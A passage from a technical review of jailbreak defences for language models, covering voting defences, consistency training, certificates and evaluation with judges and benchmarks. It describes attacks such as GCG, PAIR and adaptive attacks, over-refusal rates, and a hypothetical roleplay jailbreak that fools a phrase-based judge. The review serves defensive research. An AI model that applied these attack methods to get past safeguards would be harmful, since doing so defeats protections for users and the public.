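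Over-refusal on Llama-3 also fell, from 30.3% to 22.1% of 2,925 benign prompts. Nearly all of the gain came from OR-Bench-Hard, a set of borderline queries, where the number of blocked prompts fell from 862 to 630 out of 1,319. On the two sets drawn from XSTest, the number fell from 15 to 5 out of 1,356 on one and rose from 8 to 10 out of 250 on the other. The undefended model refused about two thirds of OR-Bench-Hard, which left much more room for improvement than there would be with a model that refuses few borderline queries. These figures count blocked responses and don't measure the quality of the recovered answers.

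The gain on benign prompts is also sensitive to the settings. With two safe variants instead of three, NeuroArmor blocked 36.1% of benign prompts, more than the undefended model. Removing any one of three parts of the editing step also raised the share blocked, to about 35%. Editing the second-to-last layer instead of the last lowered it to 6.0%, but attack success rose to 10.3%. An operator might prefer that trade-off. Such large differences between neighbouring settings are a reason to repeat the benign tests on any new model.

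NeuroArmor's protection may not come from consistency alone, because it also uses keyword rules and separate scores for suspicious wrappers and conversations. The comparison with safe variants does contribute a great deal, since attack success rose to 30.3% when Lin, Zhao and colleagues removed those variants from the detector. For prompts with no stored match, which were 82% of the jailbreak test set, NeuroArmor chooses templates for the safe variants based on words such as "phishing" and "hack". A benign question about reporting a phishing email would therefore be compared with variants about risk and refusal.

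Attacks designed with the detector in mind succeeded in 8.4% to 15.6% of cases on Llama-3 and 12.2% to 21.8% on Gemma-2, well above the rates for the prepared jailbreaks.

NeuroArmor took 20% longer than the undefended model, far less time than generating ten responses would take. Scores on MMLU (multiple-choice knowledge questions), GSM8K (school mathematics) and HumanEval (programming) didn't change, because the detector never fired on these questions. This is good for ordinary users, but it doesn't show how an intervention affects the quality of answers. NeuroArmor also requires access to the model's internals, so most customers of closed models can't use it.

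### Agreement on each token

*Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models* (Hase, Rashid and colleagues, 2025) describes RESTA, which is closer to the image-smoothing defences. A language model converts each token of the prompt into a vector, called an embedding, before processing it. RESTA makes ten copies of these embeddings and adds random noise to each copy. The model predicts the next token from each copy, and the most common prediction is added to the response.

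The vote covers only the first 20 tokens, after which the model continues the response using the original prompt, without noise. Hase and colleagues rely on the observation that a response tends to continue as it began, so one that starts with "Sorry, but I cannot" usually becomes a refusal. RESTA picks the most common token, so disagreement doesn't trigger a refusal or an alarm. It therefore needs no judge, but it refuses only if the model's own refusal wins the vote.

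Stopping the vote early saves computation. For a 300-token response, RESTA needs about 480 token predictions, compared with 3,000 for ten full responses.

Hase and colleagues tested Vicuna-13B against GCG, PAIR and a random-search attack, which combines a handwritten template with repeated random changes to the prompt. They measured benign performance with AlpacaEval and IFEval. AlpacaEval uses GPT-4o to compare a model's answers with reference answers, and the score is the share of comparisons the model wins. IFEval is another name for the InstructionFollow benchmark. All figures are percentages, and σ is the strength of the noise.

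| Defence on Vicuna-13B | GCG success | PAIR success | Random-search success | AlpacaEval | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94 | 84.1 | 96 | 61.5 | 47.0 |
| SmoothLLM | 7 | 65.8 | 68 | 27.8 | 24.0 |
| RESTA, σ = 0.4 | – | 50.0 | – | 60.5 | 44.4 |
| RESTA, σ = 0.8 | 9 | – | – | 57.7 | 31.4 |
| RESTA, σ = 1.0 | 2 | 30.4 | – | 50.3 | 27.5 |
| RESTA, different type of noise | – | – | 44 | 59.2 | 34.8 |

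RESTA does better than SmoothLLM in most of these comparisons, but no single row contains all its best results. Hase and colleagues chose the noise separately for each attack, whereas a deployed system has to use one setting for every prompt. At σ = 1.0, the only setting listed for both GCG and PAIR, the IFEval score falls from 47.0% to 27.5%, close to SmoothLLM's. The AlpacaEval score falls much less, which suggests that the answers still read well but miss specific requirements.

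For example, if the noise obscures the word "lowercase" in the request for a letter in lower case, the vote may select an opening with capitals. The model then receives the intact instruction, but the response has already violated it.

The trade-off between robustness and performance was much milder on Llama-2-7B. RESTA cut the success rate of random search from 69% to zero, while the IFEval score fell only from 38.3% to 36.8%. Very little noise was enough to break that attack. Hase and colleagues didn't test borderline queries, so these results don't include an over-refusal rate.

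### Training the model to be consistent

Training can build consistency into the model itself. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) pair a harmful request (the clean prompt) with the same request inside a jailbreak (the wrapped prompt). They keep only pairs where the model refuses the clean prompt and answers the wrapped one, which leaves between 830 and 1,330 pairs, depending on the model. They then train the model with one of two methods.

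Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) works on outputs. The model generates a response y to the clean prompt, and training makes the same response more likely after the wrapped prompt, by minimising

$$-\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t},\, p_{\text{wrapped}}).$$

Here π_θ is the model being trained and y_{<t} is the part of the response before token t. The current model generates the responses, so they follow its current refusal policy, and developers don't have to write new responses when the policy changes.

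Activation consistency training (ACT) works on hidden states. It minimises the average squared distance

$$\big\| h_{\theta}(p_{\text{wrapped}}) - h_{\theta_{\text{init}}}(p_{\text{clean}}) \big\|^2,$$

where h is the hidden state and θ_init denotes the model before training. The average covers all layers, but only the tokens that the two prompts share at the end, because training on every position made the model unstable. If the jailbreak adds text at the end, few tokens match and the method has less to work with.

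Irpan and colleagues tested four of Google's open Gemma models and its closed Gemini 2.5 Flash (the May 2025 version, without extended reasoning). They measured attack success on jailbroken prompts from ClearHarm and WildguardTest. For benign queries, they used XSTest and benign WildJailbreak requests written in the style of jailbreaks. The table gives percentages for three of the models.

| Model and training | ClearHarm attack success | WildguardTest attack success | XSTest answered | WildJailbreak answered |
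|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B, before | 71.3 | 44.4 | 74.4 | 93.3 |
| with ACT | 13.5 | 24.6 | 75.6 | 95.2 |
| with BCT | 3.5 | 17.4 | 72.1 | 90.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B, before | 76.4 | 55.5 | 93.0 | 97.1 |
| with ACT | 56.3 | 38.7 | 94.2 | 100.0 |
| with BCT | 11.0 | 18.4 | 93.0 | 89.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, before | 67.8 | 47.2 | 89.5 | 98.1 |
| with ACT | 52.2 | 24.0 | 81.4 | 95.2 |
| with BCT | 2.9 | 8.4 | 77.9 | 73.1 |

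BCT stopped far more jailbreaks than ACT on the two newer models, but it also made Gemini refuse about a quarter of the benign WildJailbreak prompts, up from 2%. Combining the two methods gave about the same results as BCT alone.

The training data may explain the extra refusals. Every wrapped prompt in the training set was harmful and every target response was a refusal, so the model could learn to refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak. A truly consistent model would answer a benign request the same way with or without an odd wrapper. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding benign examples would reduce the problem, but they didn't try this. They also chose each model's training settings by a combined score for safety and helpfulness, and some other settings for Gemini led to fewer refusals but a smaller safety gain.

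The benign measurements are rough. XSTest contributed 86 prompts and WildJailbreak 105, so ACT's fall from 89.5% to 81.4% on Gemini amounts to seven prompts. The judge, a prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash, agreed with human labels on 79% of the benign cases that Irpan and colleagues checked, though they had picked difficult ones. The judge recorded only whether the model refused, so the measurements would miss a drop in the quality of its answers.

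MMLU scores are a separate check on capability. After BCT on jailbreaks, Gemma 3 27B's score rose from 81.4% to 82.7%. Gemini scored 85.4% after BCT, while the untrained model scored 90.3% in the paper's other experiments. If the two Gemini tests were run in the same way, BCT lowered Gemini's score by about five points, a drop the paper doesn't discuss.

### Training on the model's own attempts

BCT shows the model a finished refusal to imitate. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* proposes a method, OPCT, that corrects the model's own responses instead. The model being trained, called the student, sees the wrapped prompt and writes a response. A frozen copy of the original model, the teacher, sees the clean prompt and calculates how likely it would have been to write the same tokens. For each token y_t, the difference is

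$$\delta_t = \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t},\, p_{\text{wrapped}}) - \log \pi_T(y_t \mid y_{<t},\, p_{\text{clean}}),$$

where π_T is the teacher. If the student starts to comply with a jailbreak, the teacher gives those tokens a low probability, δ_t is large, and training makes them less likely. The student then writes a new response, so the corrections keep up with its current behaviour.

For jailbreaks, the training set had 100 harmful requests with PAIR versions of each, and the test set had 100 others. The models were Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b, all open models from 2025. Without training, prepared attacks succeeded in 32%, 38% and 36% of cases, respectively. OPCT lowered these rates to 0%, 0% and 1%, and BCT lowered them to 0%, 4% and 0%, so the two methods performed similarly.

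A stronger test used an attacking model trained separately against each defended model. The attacker succeeded in 97% of cases on average against the untrained models and close to 0% against OPCT. The paper gives conflicting figures for BCT. The abstract gives an 87% success rate for the defence, the introduction gives 87% for the attacker, and the results section gives an average of 5% for the attacker. The 5% figure fits the detailed results, where the attacker's success rate was 12% on Qwen3-4B, 4% on Qwen3-8B and about the same as against OPCT on gpt-oss-20b. On these numbers, OPCT has a modest advantage over BCT.

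The larger difference between BCT and OPCT was in capability. After jailbreak training with BCT, gpt-oss-20b scored below 10% on each of three benchmarks, which cover graduate-level science, instruction-following and mathematics. With OPCT, it kept a substantial part of its ability and refused far fewer benign queries than with BCT.

The training settings may explain part of BCT's poor results. Its learning rate in these tests was ten times that of OPCT, and gpt-oss-20b went through the 100 training examples nine times, whereas Irpan and colleagues trained for a single pass. Training the three jailbreak models took about 16 hours with OPCT, compared with 0.3 hours with BCT.

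### What training saves and what it gives up

A model trained for consistency writes one response to the user's original prompt. The training requires extra compute once, and each query then takes roughly as much compute as it did before. A voting defence generates extra responses for every query, including those from the great majority of users, who aren't attempting a jailbreak.

A model trained for consistency produces only a refusal, with no vote for the operator to inspect. When a voting defence refuses a query, the operator can log that, for example, seven of ten copies led to refusals and three to answers, and a reviewer can read all ten. The operator could still sample the trained model repeatedly to see how often it refuses, but that brings back the extra computation of repeated queries.

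Over-refusal is also harder to correct in a trained model, because the developer has to train it again and repeat the tests. An operator using a vote can change the threshold within minutes and apply different thresholds to different users.

BCT and OPCT also depend on the model's existing behaviour, because they copy its response to the clean prompt. If the model answers a plain harmful request, they can teach it to answer the wrapped version too. Irpan and colleagues avoided this by removing such cases from the training data, but that doesn't teach the model to refuse those requests.

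## What a vote can add, and what a certificate proves

A vote can only reinforce what the model already does with most altered copies of a prompt. Its effect depends on the number of copies, N, and on α, the chance that the judge labels the response to one copy a refusal.

### From one copy to ten

Suppose the defence draws each copy independently, so that every copy has the same chance α of a refusal. The number of refusals then behaves like the number of heads in N tosses of a biased coin. The chance of exactly t refusals is $b_t=\binom{N}{t}\alpha^t(1-\alpha)^{N-t}$, where the first factor counts the orders in which t refusals and N − t answers can occur. The vote favours refusal if at least half of the responses are refusals, so its chance of doing so is

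$$P_N(\alpha) = \sum_{t\,\ge\,N/2} b_t.$$

Robey and colleagues derive this formula for jailbreaks and call the result the defence success probability. Ties count as refusals, so five refusals out of ten copies are enough.

| α for this prompt | Chance of refusal, two copies | Chance of refusal, ten copies |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.190 | 0.002 |
| 0.3 | 0.510 | 0.150 |
| 0.4 | 0.640 | 0.367 |
| 0.5 | 0.750 | 0.623 |
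| 0.7 | 0.910 | 0.953 |
| 0.9 | 0.990 | above 0.999 |

If α is 0.7 for a jailbreak, using ten copies instead of one raises the chance of a refusal from 70% to 95.3%. If α is 0.4, it lowers the chance from 40% to 36.7%. The break-even point for ten copies is about 0.42. It would be exactly 0.5 if the defence settled ties with a coin toss or used an odd number of copies.

If the defence uses a refusal judge, the same table gives the over-refusal rate for a benign query. When the model refuses one in ten of the altered copies, the vote refuses the query only 0.2% of the time. When it refuses four in ten, the vote barely helps, and at five in ten the vote raises the chance of refusal to 62%. Voting therefore works well against occasional mistaken refusals, but it doesn't help a user whose query the model refuses about half the time.

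With two copies, the tie rule raises the refusal rate of every prompt that the model sometimes refuses and sometimes answers. A benign query with α = 0.1 has a 19% chance of refusal, compared with 10% for one copy. Robey and colleagues use two copies to show how much one extra query can help, and report large falls in GCG's success rate. Part of that improvement comes from the tie rule, which also increases refusals of benign queries.

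### Why an average misleads

The formula applies to one prompt at a time. A test usually measures the share of altered copies that the model refuses across many prompts. That share is an average of α, and using it in the formula can give a badly wrong answer.

Suppose the model refuses every altered copy of half the jailbreaks in a test, and 40% of the copies of the other half. The average α is 0.7, for which the formula gives a refusal rate of 95%. The vote actually refuses all of the first half and 36.7% of the second, or 68% overall, slightly less than the 70% for a single copy. The rate falls to 62% with 20 copies and approaches 50% as N grows, because the vote eventually lets through every jailbreak in the second half.

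*Are More LLM Calls All You Need?* (2024) shows that accuracy can rise and then fall as the number of votes grows, because extra votes help on easy queries and hurt on hard ones. For example, if half the jailbreaks have α = 0.8 and half have α = 0.4, the refusal rate rises from 60% with one copy to 63% with five, then drops towards 50% as more copies are added. An evaluator who stops at a small N can miss this drop.

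*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found a mixture of this kind when the open model GPT-OSS-120B checked the work of coding agents against yes-or-no criteria. For 80.2% of the criteria, the model was right in most of nine runs, and voting brought its accuracy close to 100%. For the other 19.8%, adding more votes made the wrong answer more likely to win. The split is partly circular if, as seems likely, the same nine runs both defined the groups and supplied the votes. But the result still shows that voting can hurt in a large group of cases even when average accuracy is good.

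In jailbreak tests, the attack success rate alone leaves the same ambiguity. In one of Lin and colleagues' tests, PAIR still succeeded in 72% to 78% of cases against a vote over ten copies, with a tenth of the characters disrupted. If α was the same for every prompt, it must have been about 0.35, and a single copy would have given more protection than the vote. Alternatively, the model may have refused nearly every copy of about a quarter of the prompts and answered nearly every copy of the rest, in which case the number of copies made little difference.

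A cheap test can help. Liu (2026), in *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference*, shows that two independent responses per prompt reveal how much the success probability varies between prompts. For altered copies, this means drawing two copies of each jailbreak and recording whether the model refuses both, one or neither:

| Jailbreaks in the test | Refuses both | Refuses one | Refuses neither |
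|---|---|---|---|
| All have α = 0.7 | 49% | 42% | 9% |
| Half have α = 1, half have α = 0.4 | 58% | 24% | 18% |

Liu proves that three votes are certain to beat one if split pairs are more than twice as common as pairs in which both responses are wrong. The first set of results meets this condition, with 42% of pairs split and 9% both wrong, but the second does not, with 24% split and 18% both wrong. For the second set, the refusal rate with three votes could range from 67.6% to 77.9%, and the mixture in the example gives the lowest rate in that range.

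These percentages assume a very large test. With only a few hundred prompts, an evaluator must also allow for sampling error, which Liu gives a method for doing. Liu's experiments used two text-classification benchmarks and no jailbreaks, but the mathematics applies to any yes-or-no outcome, including responses to freshly drawn altered copies of a prompt. In one comparison, a model that was less accurate than another on a single call became more accurate after voting, so a ranking based on single responses may change when votes are used.

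### SmoothLLM's certificate

Robey and colleagues calculate α from an assumption about the attack instead of measuring it. This gives them a certificate, a mathematical lower bound on the defence's chance of success.

They treat a jailbreak as a harmful request G followed by an adversarial suffix S. The suffix is k-unstable if, for any string S′ of the same length,

$$\text{JB}\big(\text{LLM}([G;S'])\big)=0 \iff d_H(S,S')\ge k,$$

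where $d_H$ is the number of positions at which the two strings differ. In other words, the attack fails if at least k characters of the suffix change, and works if fewer do.

What remains is to count how often the random changes hit the suffix. Let $m_G$ be the length of the request, $m_S$ the length of the suffix, m the length of the whole prompt, and M the number of characters that the defence swaps. Let u be the chance that a random replacement is the same as the original character, which is 1 in 100 for SmoothLLM. Then

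$$\alpha=\sum_{i\ge k} h_i\,r_i,\qquad h_i=\binom{m_S}{i}\binom{m_G}{M-i}\Big/\binom{m}{M},\qquad r_i=\sum_{\ell=k}^{i}\binom{i}{\ell}(1-u)^{\ell}\,u^{i-\ell}.$$

Here $h_i$ is the chance that exactly i of the M swaps land in the suffix, and $r_i$ is the chance that at least k of those i swaps really change a character.

(The June 2024 version of the paper has $\binom{M}{i}$ where the count requires $\binom{m_S}{i}$. For the lengths and settings below, that would keep α under 0.0005, and the defence would almost never work. Their plots show high success probabilities, so the mistake is probably only in the text.)

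Take the average prompt from the attacks on Llama 2, with 95 of its 168 characters in the suffix. At q = 10%, the defence swaps 16 characters, of which about nine land in the suffix and seven in the harmful request. At q = 5%, it swaps eight, and between four and five land in the suffix. The formulas then give these results for ten copies:

| Changes needed to break the attack (k) | α at q = 5% | Vote refuses | α at q = 10% | Vote refuses |
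|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.986 | over 99.9% | over 0.999 | over 99.9% |
| 5 | 0.499 | 62% | 0.991 | over 99.9% |
| 8 | 0.008 | under 0.1% | 0.780 | 99% |

At q = 5%, the guarantee falls from near certainty to zero as k rises from 2 to 8, so a certificate means little unless someone has measured k for the attack in question.

The "if and only if" in the definition combines two claims. The first is that the attack always survives fewer than k changes. This claim is harmless because, if the attack sometimes fails sooner, the true α is higher than the formula gives and the result is still a valid lower bound. The riskier claim is that k or more changes always break the attack. Taken literally, this covers every string of the same length, including any other suffix that GCG might have found for the same request. Another working suffix that differs from the original in k or more places would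 refute it.

The definition also holds the harmful request fixed, although SmoothLLM alters the whole prompt. Robey and colleagues' results suggest that this difference matters. When they swapped 10% of the characters in the suffix alone, the attack success rate fell below 1%. SmoothLLM at q = 10% swaps about as many characters in the suffix, but with two copies GCG still succeeded in 13.9% of cases on Vicuna and 3.1% on Llama 2. An attack on two copies succeeds only if both responses count as jailbreaks, so the rate for single copies must have been at least as high. The rates are probably higher because SmoothLLM also damages the request, and the phrase-list judge counts complaints about garbled text as jailbreaks.

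Cohen and colleagues calculate the certificate for an image from the votes on that image. SmoothLLM's certificate depends on assumed values for k and the suffix length, but the operator of a deployed defence doesn't know either value for an incoming prompt, or even whether the prompt is an attack.

### Allowing some copies to survive

Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested the k-unstable assumption on the 7B versions of Llama 2 and Vicuna, using GCG and PAIR attacks on 500 harmful requests. Attack success didn't drop suddenly to zero at some number of changes. It fell quickly at first and then levelled off, roughly following

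$$\text{ASR}(i)\approx ae^{-bi}+c,$$

where i is the number of changed characters and c is a floor that further changes don't remove. They explain the curve by supposing that an attack depends on a few critical characters, so each random change has some chance of hitting one.

They therefore replace k-instability with a weaker condition. A suffix is (k, ε)-unstable if, once the defence has changed at least k of its characters, the altered prompt still jailbreaks the model with probability at most ε. The per-copy refusal probability then satisfies

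$$\alpha\;\ge\;(1-\varepsilon)\sum_{i\ge k} h_i,$$

where $h_i$ is again the chance that exactly i swaps land in the suffix. The vote formula is the same as before. (The bound counts every swap in the suffix as a change. Allowing for replacements that match the original would lower it slightly.)

This relaxes the assumption in two ways. A few altered copies may still work, and the probability covers only the changes the defence makes, so other suffixes an attacker might find don't affect it. But someone has to estimate k and ε from real attacks, separately for each model, attack and kind of change.

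Kumarappan and Mehrotra consider an organisation that wants a 95% defence success probability for Llama 2 against GCG. For character swaps, their fitted curve is $0.292e^{-0.376k}+0.013$, which first falls below 0.05 at k = 6. Their example uses a 240-character prompt with a 100-character suffix and q = 10%, so the defence swaps 24 characters. The chance that at least six land in the suffix is 0.978, so α is at least 0.95 × 0.978 = 0.929. They conclude that ten copies are typically enough. By their formula, two copies give 99.5% and ten give 99.998%.

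A figure as high as 99.998% should make a reader suspicious, and the weak point is the estimate of ε. ε is defined for a single suffix, but the curve used to estimate it is fitted to many suffixes pooled together. If the 5% of surviving copies all come from a few suffixes that survive nearly every change, the vote won't stop those attacks, and the defence's success rate stays near 95% however many copies are used. An evaluator could check whether the average hides such suffixes by altering each suffix many times and reporting how much α varies between suffixes.

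The curve also seems to include attacks that never worked, since it gives an attack success rate of only about 31% at zero changes. If 5% of all the attacks still work after six changes, that is about 16% of those that worked unchanged, which are the ones a defence has to stop. Kumarappan and Mehrotra applied the changes only to the suffixes, so their data leave out any effect of damage to the request. The worked case also treats the fitted curve as exact, ignoring sampling error.

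The guarantee can easily disappear for patches, which replace one unbroken run of characters. The fitted curve for patches on Llama 2 is $0.165e^{-0.112k}+0.043$. A patch would have to change 28 characters of the suffix to bring this below 0.05, but a patch in the worked case has only 24, so no value of k gives a certificate at ε = 0.05 with those settings. No number of changes would bring ε below the curve's floor of about 4%.

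PAIR generally had a higher floor and a slower decline than GCG. PAIR prompts have no separate suffix, so an evaluator first has to decide which part of the text to count as S.

### A bound for any voting defence

Lin and colleagues give a more general result for DR-Smoothing and other voting defences. It doesn't mention suffixes or characters. For the vote to refuse a jailbreak with probability at least 1 − ε, they require

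$$\alpha\;\ge\;\frac12+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\varepsilon)}{2N}}.$$

Here ε is the chance that the whole vote fails, not the share of copies that survive. The bound comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far the average of independent results is likely to differ from its expected value.

The bound is loose for the numbers of copies that these defences use, although Lin and colleagues call it tight. With N = 10 and ε = 0.05, it requires α = 0.887. The exact formula already gives a 95.3% chance of a successful vote at α = 0.7, and 99.97% at 0.887. To certify 95% at α = 0.7, the bound would require 38 copies instead of ten. With five copies or fewer, it requires an α greater than 1, which is impossible, so it can't be applied to the two-copy setting that Lin and colleagues also tested. Meeting the condition is sufficient for a successful vote but not necessary. Since a computer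 can calculate the exact sum almost instantly, there is little reason to use the bound for small N.

Lin and colleagues then connect α to the disruption strength q by assuming that

$$\alpha(q)\ge\alpha(0)+Lq, \qquad \alpha(0)=0.$$

The first part requires the refusal rate to rise by at least L for each unit of disruption. The paper calls L a Lipschitz constant, but a Lipschitz constant is a maximum rate of change, and L here is a minimum. The second part is cautious because it assumes that the unaltered jailbreak always works.

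An attack that fails only after a certain number of changes violates the linear assumption. For the average Llama 2 prompt with k = 8, the defence swaps fewer than eight characters until q reaches about 4.8%, so α is zero in that range and no positive L fits. The k-unstable model and the linear model can't both describe that attack. The linear increase must also end at some point, because α can't exceed 1, and a phrase-list judge can make α fall once the text is too garbled.

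Lin and colleagues argue that their repair step should help because it changes the prompt further and so raises L. But a repair can also restore what the disruption broke, which would lower L. Only measurements of α with and without the repair can settle this for a given attack, and they would make the linear assumption unnecessary.

### Which attacks the certificates cover

SmoothLLM's certificate covers suffixes that always fail after k changes. The (k, ε) version covers suffixes that usually fail, as long as the attacks used for the estimate resemble those the system will face. Lin and colleagues' bound covers any jailbreak with a high enough α, meaning that the vote works if the model already refuses most altered copies. None of the three covers a new attack before someone has measured it, or an attacker who looks for prompts that still work after being altered.

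Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) avoid assumptions about fragility in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*. They hide all but a random subset of the user's tokens in each copy, have a specially trained Llama-3 model label what is left as safe or harmful, and take a vote. An attacker who edits R tokens can influence only the copies where at least one of them is visible. If p is the true share of copies with the leading label and s is the share with a visible edited token, the label keeps its majority under any edit of R tokens whenever p − s > 1/2. The method estimates a lower limit for p from the votes and abstains if there is no clear majority.

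The condition that Cheng and colleagues give for R is weaker than this. For two labels it reduces to p > s. Suppose all the copies have the same label and 60% of them contain an edited token. The condition is met, but the attacker could flip the labels of that 60% and win the vote. Cheng and colleagues' certified sizes are therefore unreliable unless they used a stricter rule to calculate them.

Even the correct condition can't cover an attack that makes up at least half of the user's text, because at least half of the copies would then contain an attacker's token. The average GCG suffix against Llama 2 took up more than half of the prompt's characters, so the condition probably wouldn't cover it. Erase-and-check can still cover a suffix of this size if it deletes enough tokens and its filter recognises the plain request.

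### Why none of them protects benign answers

The three bounds on voting defences are lower limits on the chance of refusing a jailbreak. A defence that refuses everything, which has α = 1 for every prompt, therefore scores perfectly on each bound. Cheng and colleagues' certificate limits changes to a label, so if the model wrongly labels a benign query as harmful, the certificate can only guarantee that the mistake is stable.

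Lin and colleagues' inequality can in principle be reversed to bound over-refusal. A vote over ten copies refuses a benign query at most 5% of the time if α for that query is no more than 0.113. (The exact limit is about 0.22.) But using this bound requires knowing the query's α, which the theory offers no way to calculate. The number k describes how an adversarial suffix breaks, and a benign query has no such suffix. Its α depends on how the model reacts to damaged wording, which differs between a request for a letter and a question that depends on one technical term.

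Even that bound would cover only refusals. The formula counts labels, and a poor answer to a garbled question gets the same label as a good answer to the original. Response quality also depends on which text the defence returns after the vote, and none of these calculations include that choice. The researchers therefore measure the effect on benign queries by experiment. Cheng and colleagues, for example, report 94.1% "benign utility" for their method and 74.3% for defences that alter characters, but their certificate covers neither figure.

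## Testing on harmful queries

Certificates don't cover most real attacks, so the evidence for a consistency defence comes mainly from experiments. An evaluator attacks a model with and without the defence and compares the two attack success rates. The comparison depends heavily on which requests the evaluator chooses and how accurate the judge is.

### Running the test

Many published tests take their harmful requests from one of three public lists. AdvBench appeared with the GCG attack in 2023. HarmBench has 400 text requests sorted into categories. JailbreakBench has 100 requests and standardises the attack prompts and the judge, so that different defences are tested in the same way. These lists can contain near-duplicates, which make a test look larger than it is. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) combined AdvBench with HarmBench and removed duplicates, leaving 491 requests from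 AdvBench and 385 from HarmBench.

A basic test then has five steps:

1. Give the undefended model the plain requests, to see which ones it refuses without an attack.
2. Apply each attack to each request and save the resulting prompts.
3. Give the saved prompts to the undefended model and to the defended one, with the same settings.
4. Have a judge label the text that the user would receive, and have people check a sample of the responses labelled harmful and of those labelled harmless.
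5. Report the number of successes and the number of requests for each attack, with a margin of error.

This is a static test, so it doesn't measure how the defence holds up against an attacker who adapts to it.

Saved attack prompts become less effective as developers update their models. For example, the original GCG paper reported a 34.5% success rate when suffixes from Vicuna were replayed on GPT-4, but Robey and colleagues got only 5.6% about two months later. They suspect that OpenAI had patched the model in the meantime.

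Newer tests use a wider range of attacks. Scale AI's *Fortress* describes the FORTRESS benchmark, which has about 1,010 adversarial prompts written by experts on subjects such as weapons, terrorism and financial crime. A panel of language models marks the answers, using a separate marking scheme for each prompt. Scale AI has published 500 of the prompts and keeps the others private, so that developers can't train on them.

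*FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), a press release from a non-profit research group, describes a test that automatically combined more than 60 published jailbreak techniques. FAR.AI ran 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 expert-guided ones against each of four models. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one area, such as cybersecurity. FAR.AI found 448 universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.5, 249 on Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The last two models may still have answered some harmful requests, because an attack that worked on 70% of them would not have counted. The result therefore doesn't support the claim in the release's subtitle that these models "did not fail once".

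FAR.AI tested the developers' own safeguards without adding a voting defence, but the results matter for anyone testing a vote on a current model. If known attacks rarely work on the model without the vote, a static test will show almost no benefit from adding it, even if it would help against stronger attacks.

### SmoothLLM's early results

The best-known static results for a voting defence come from models released in 2023. Without a defence, GCG succeeded in 98% of cases on Vicuna and about 51% on Llama 2. SmoothLLM reduced both rates to below 1% when it used character swaps and more than six copies of the prompt.

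Robey and colleagues also ran SmoothLLM on JailbreakBench, using ten copies of each prompt with 5% of the characters changed in each copy. The table gives attack success rates in percent.

| Attack and defence | Vicuna | Llama 2 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG, no defence | 58 | 2 | 34 | 1 |
| GCG, SmoothLLM | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| PAIR, no defence | 82 | 4 | 76 | 50 |
| PAIR, SmoothLLM | 47 | 1 | 12 | 25 |

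SmoothLLM cut GCG's success rate to almost zero on Vicuna and GPT-3.5, but only roughly halved PAIR's on Vicuna and GPT-4. This is probably because random typos break a GCG suffix but leave most of a PAIR prompt readable. If a defence swaps 5% of the characters, about 77% of five-letter words remain intact, and the model can usually infer the others.

Results for a perplexity filter, a much simpler defence in the same tests, support this explanation. The filter rejects text to which a language model assigns very low probability, such as a typical GCG suffix. It lowered GCG's average success rate from 23.75% to 0.5%, about as far as SmoothLLM did, but lowered PAIR's rate on Vicuna only from 82% to 81%. The GPT-3.5 results fit this pattern less well, since the filter lowered PAIR's rate there from 76% to 15%. Perhaps the PAIR prompts for that model contained more unusual text.

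Without a defence, GCG succeeded on Llama 2 in about 51% of cases in the AdvBench test but only 2% in the JailbreakBench test. The two tests used different requests and judges, and possibly suffixes of different strength, so it isn't clear which difference mattered most. Because the undefended rate on JailbreakBench was already so low, the 1% rate with SmoothLLM is no evidence that it protected Llama 2 in that test.

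Another problem with Robey and colleagues' main comparison chart is that it plots only the best of 30 combinations of settings for each case (five values of q with six numbers of copies), which can make the defence look stronger than it is. Suppose every combination lets through 3% of attacks on average and is tested on its own set of 100 requests. Any one combination has a 4.8% chance of recording no successful attacks, but the chance that at least one of the 30 does so is 77%. The real effect would be smaller, because the combinations were tested on the same attack prompts. An evaluator can avoid this bias by choosing the settings on one set of requests and reporting results on another.

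Choosing settings this way may explain some of the disagreement between tests. Robey and colleagues report that SmoothLLM reduced PAIR's success on GPT-3.5 by a factor of 29, while the fixed settings in the table give a factor of about six. They also report near-zero success for the random-search attack, whereas Hase and colleagues found that it succeeded against SmoothLLM in 68% of cases on Vicuna-13B.

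### Mistakes by the judge

Robey and colleagues noticed that, with four copies or fewer, changing 20% of the characters sometimes gave a higher attack success rate than changing a smaller share. More damage to a fragile attack should make it fail more often. They traced the increase to the phrase-list judge, which counts a model's complaint about garbled text as a jailbreak.

The vote explains why the effect appears with few copies. Suppose no response is harmful, but 30% of the altered copies produce such a complaint. With two copies, both responses are complaints 9% of the time, so the test records an attack success rate of 9%. With ten copies, at least six must be complaints, which happens 4.7% of the time. A judge with a separate label for responses that neither help nor refuse would avoid the error.

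The opposite mistake, counting a harmful response as a refusal, is harder to detect when the same judge supplies the defence's votes and scores its output. Suppose a jailbreak has the model play a character who keeps saying "I'm just a simple chemist", and the model gives harmful instructions in all ten responses. If the judge uses a list of refusal phrases that includes "I'm just", it counts all ten as refusals. The defence then returns one of the harmful responses, and the judge scores this as a successful defence. A second judge would catch the mistake only if it didn't rely on the same phrases.

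Using a language model as the judge removes the dependence on fixed phrases but brings other errors. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared such judges with human labels. The researchers attacked four open models using 100 HarmBench requests and screened the responses with a judge called StrongREJECT. People then labelled 6,642 responses that StrongREJECT had marked as harmful, and agreed that 1,437 (22%) were harmful. (The paper attaches the percentages to the wrong groups, but the counts are clear.) Four other judges, including Llama Guard 3 and HarmBench's own classifier, did only slightly better than chance on a balanced sample of these responses.

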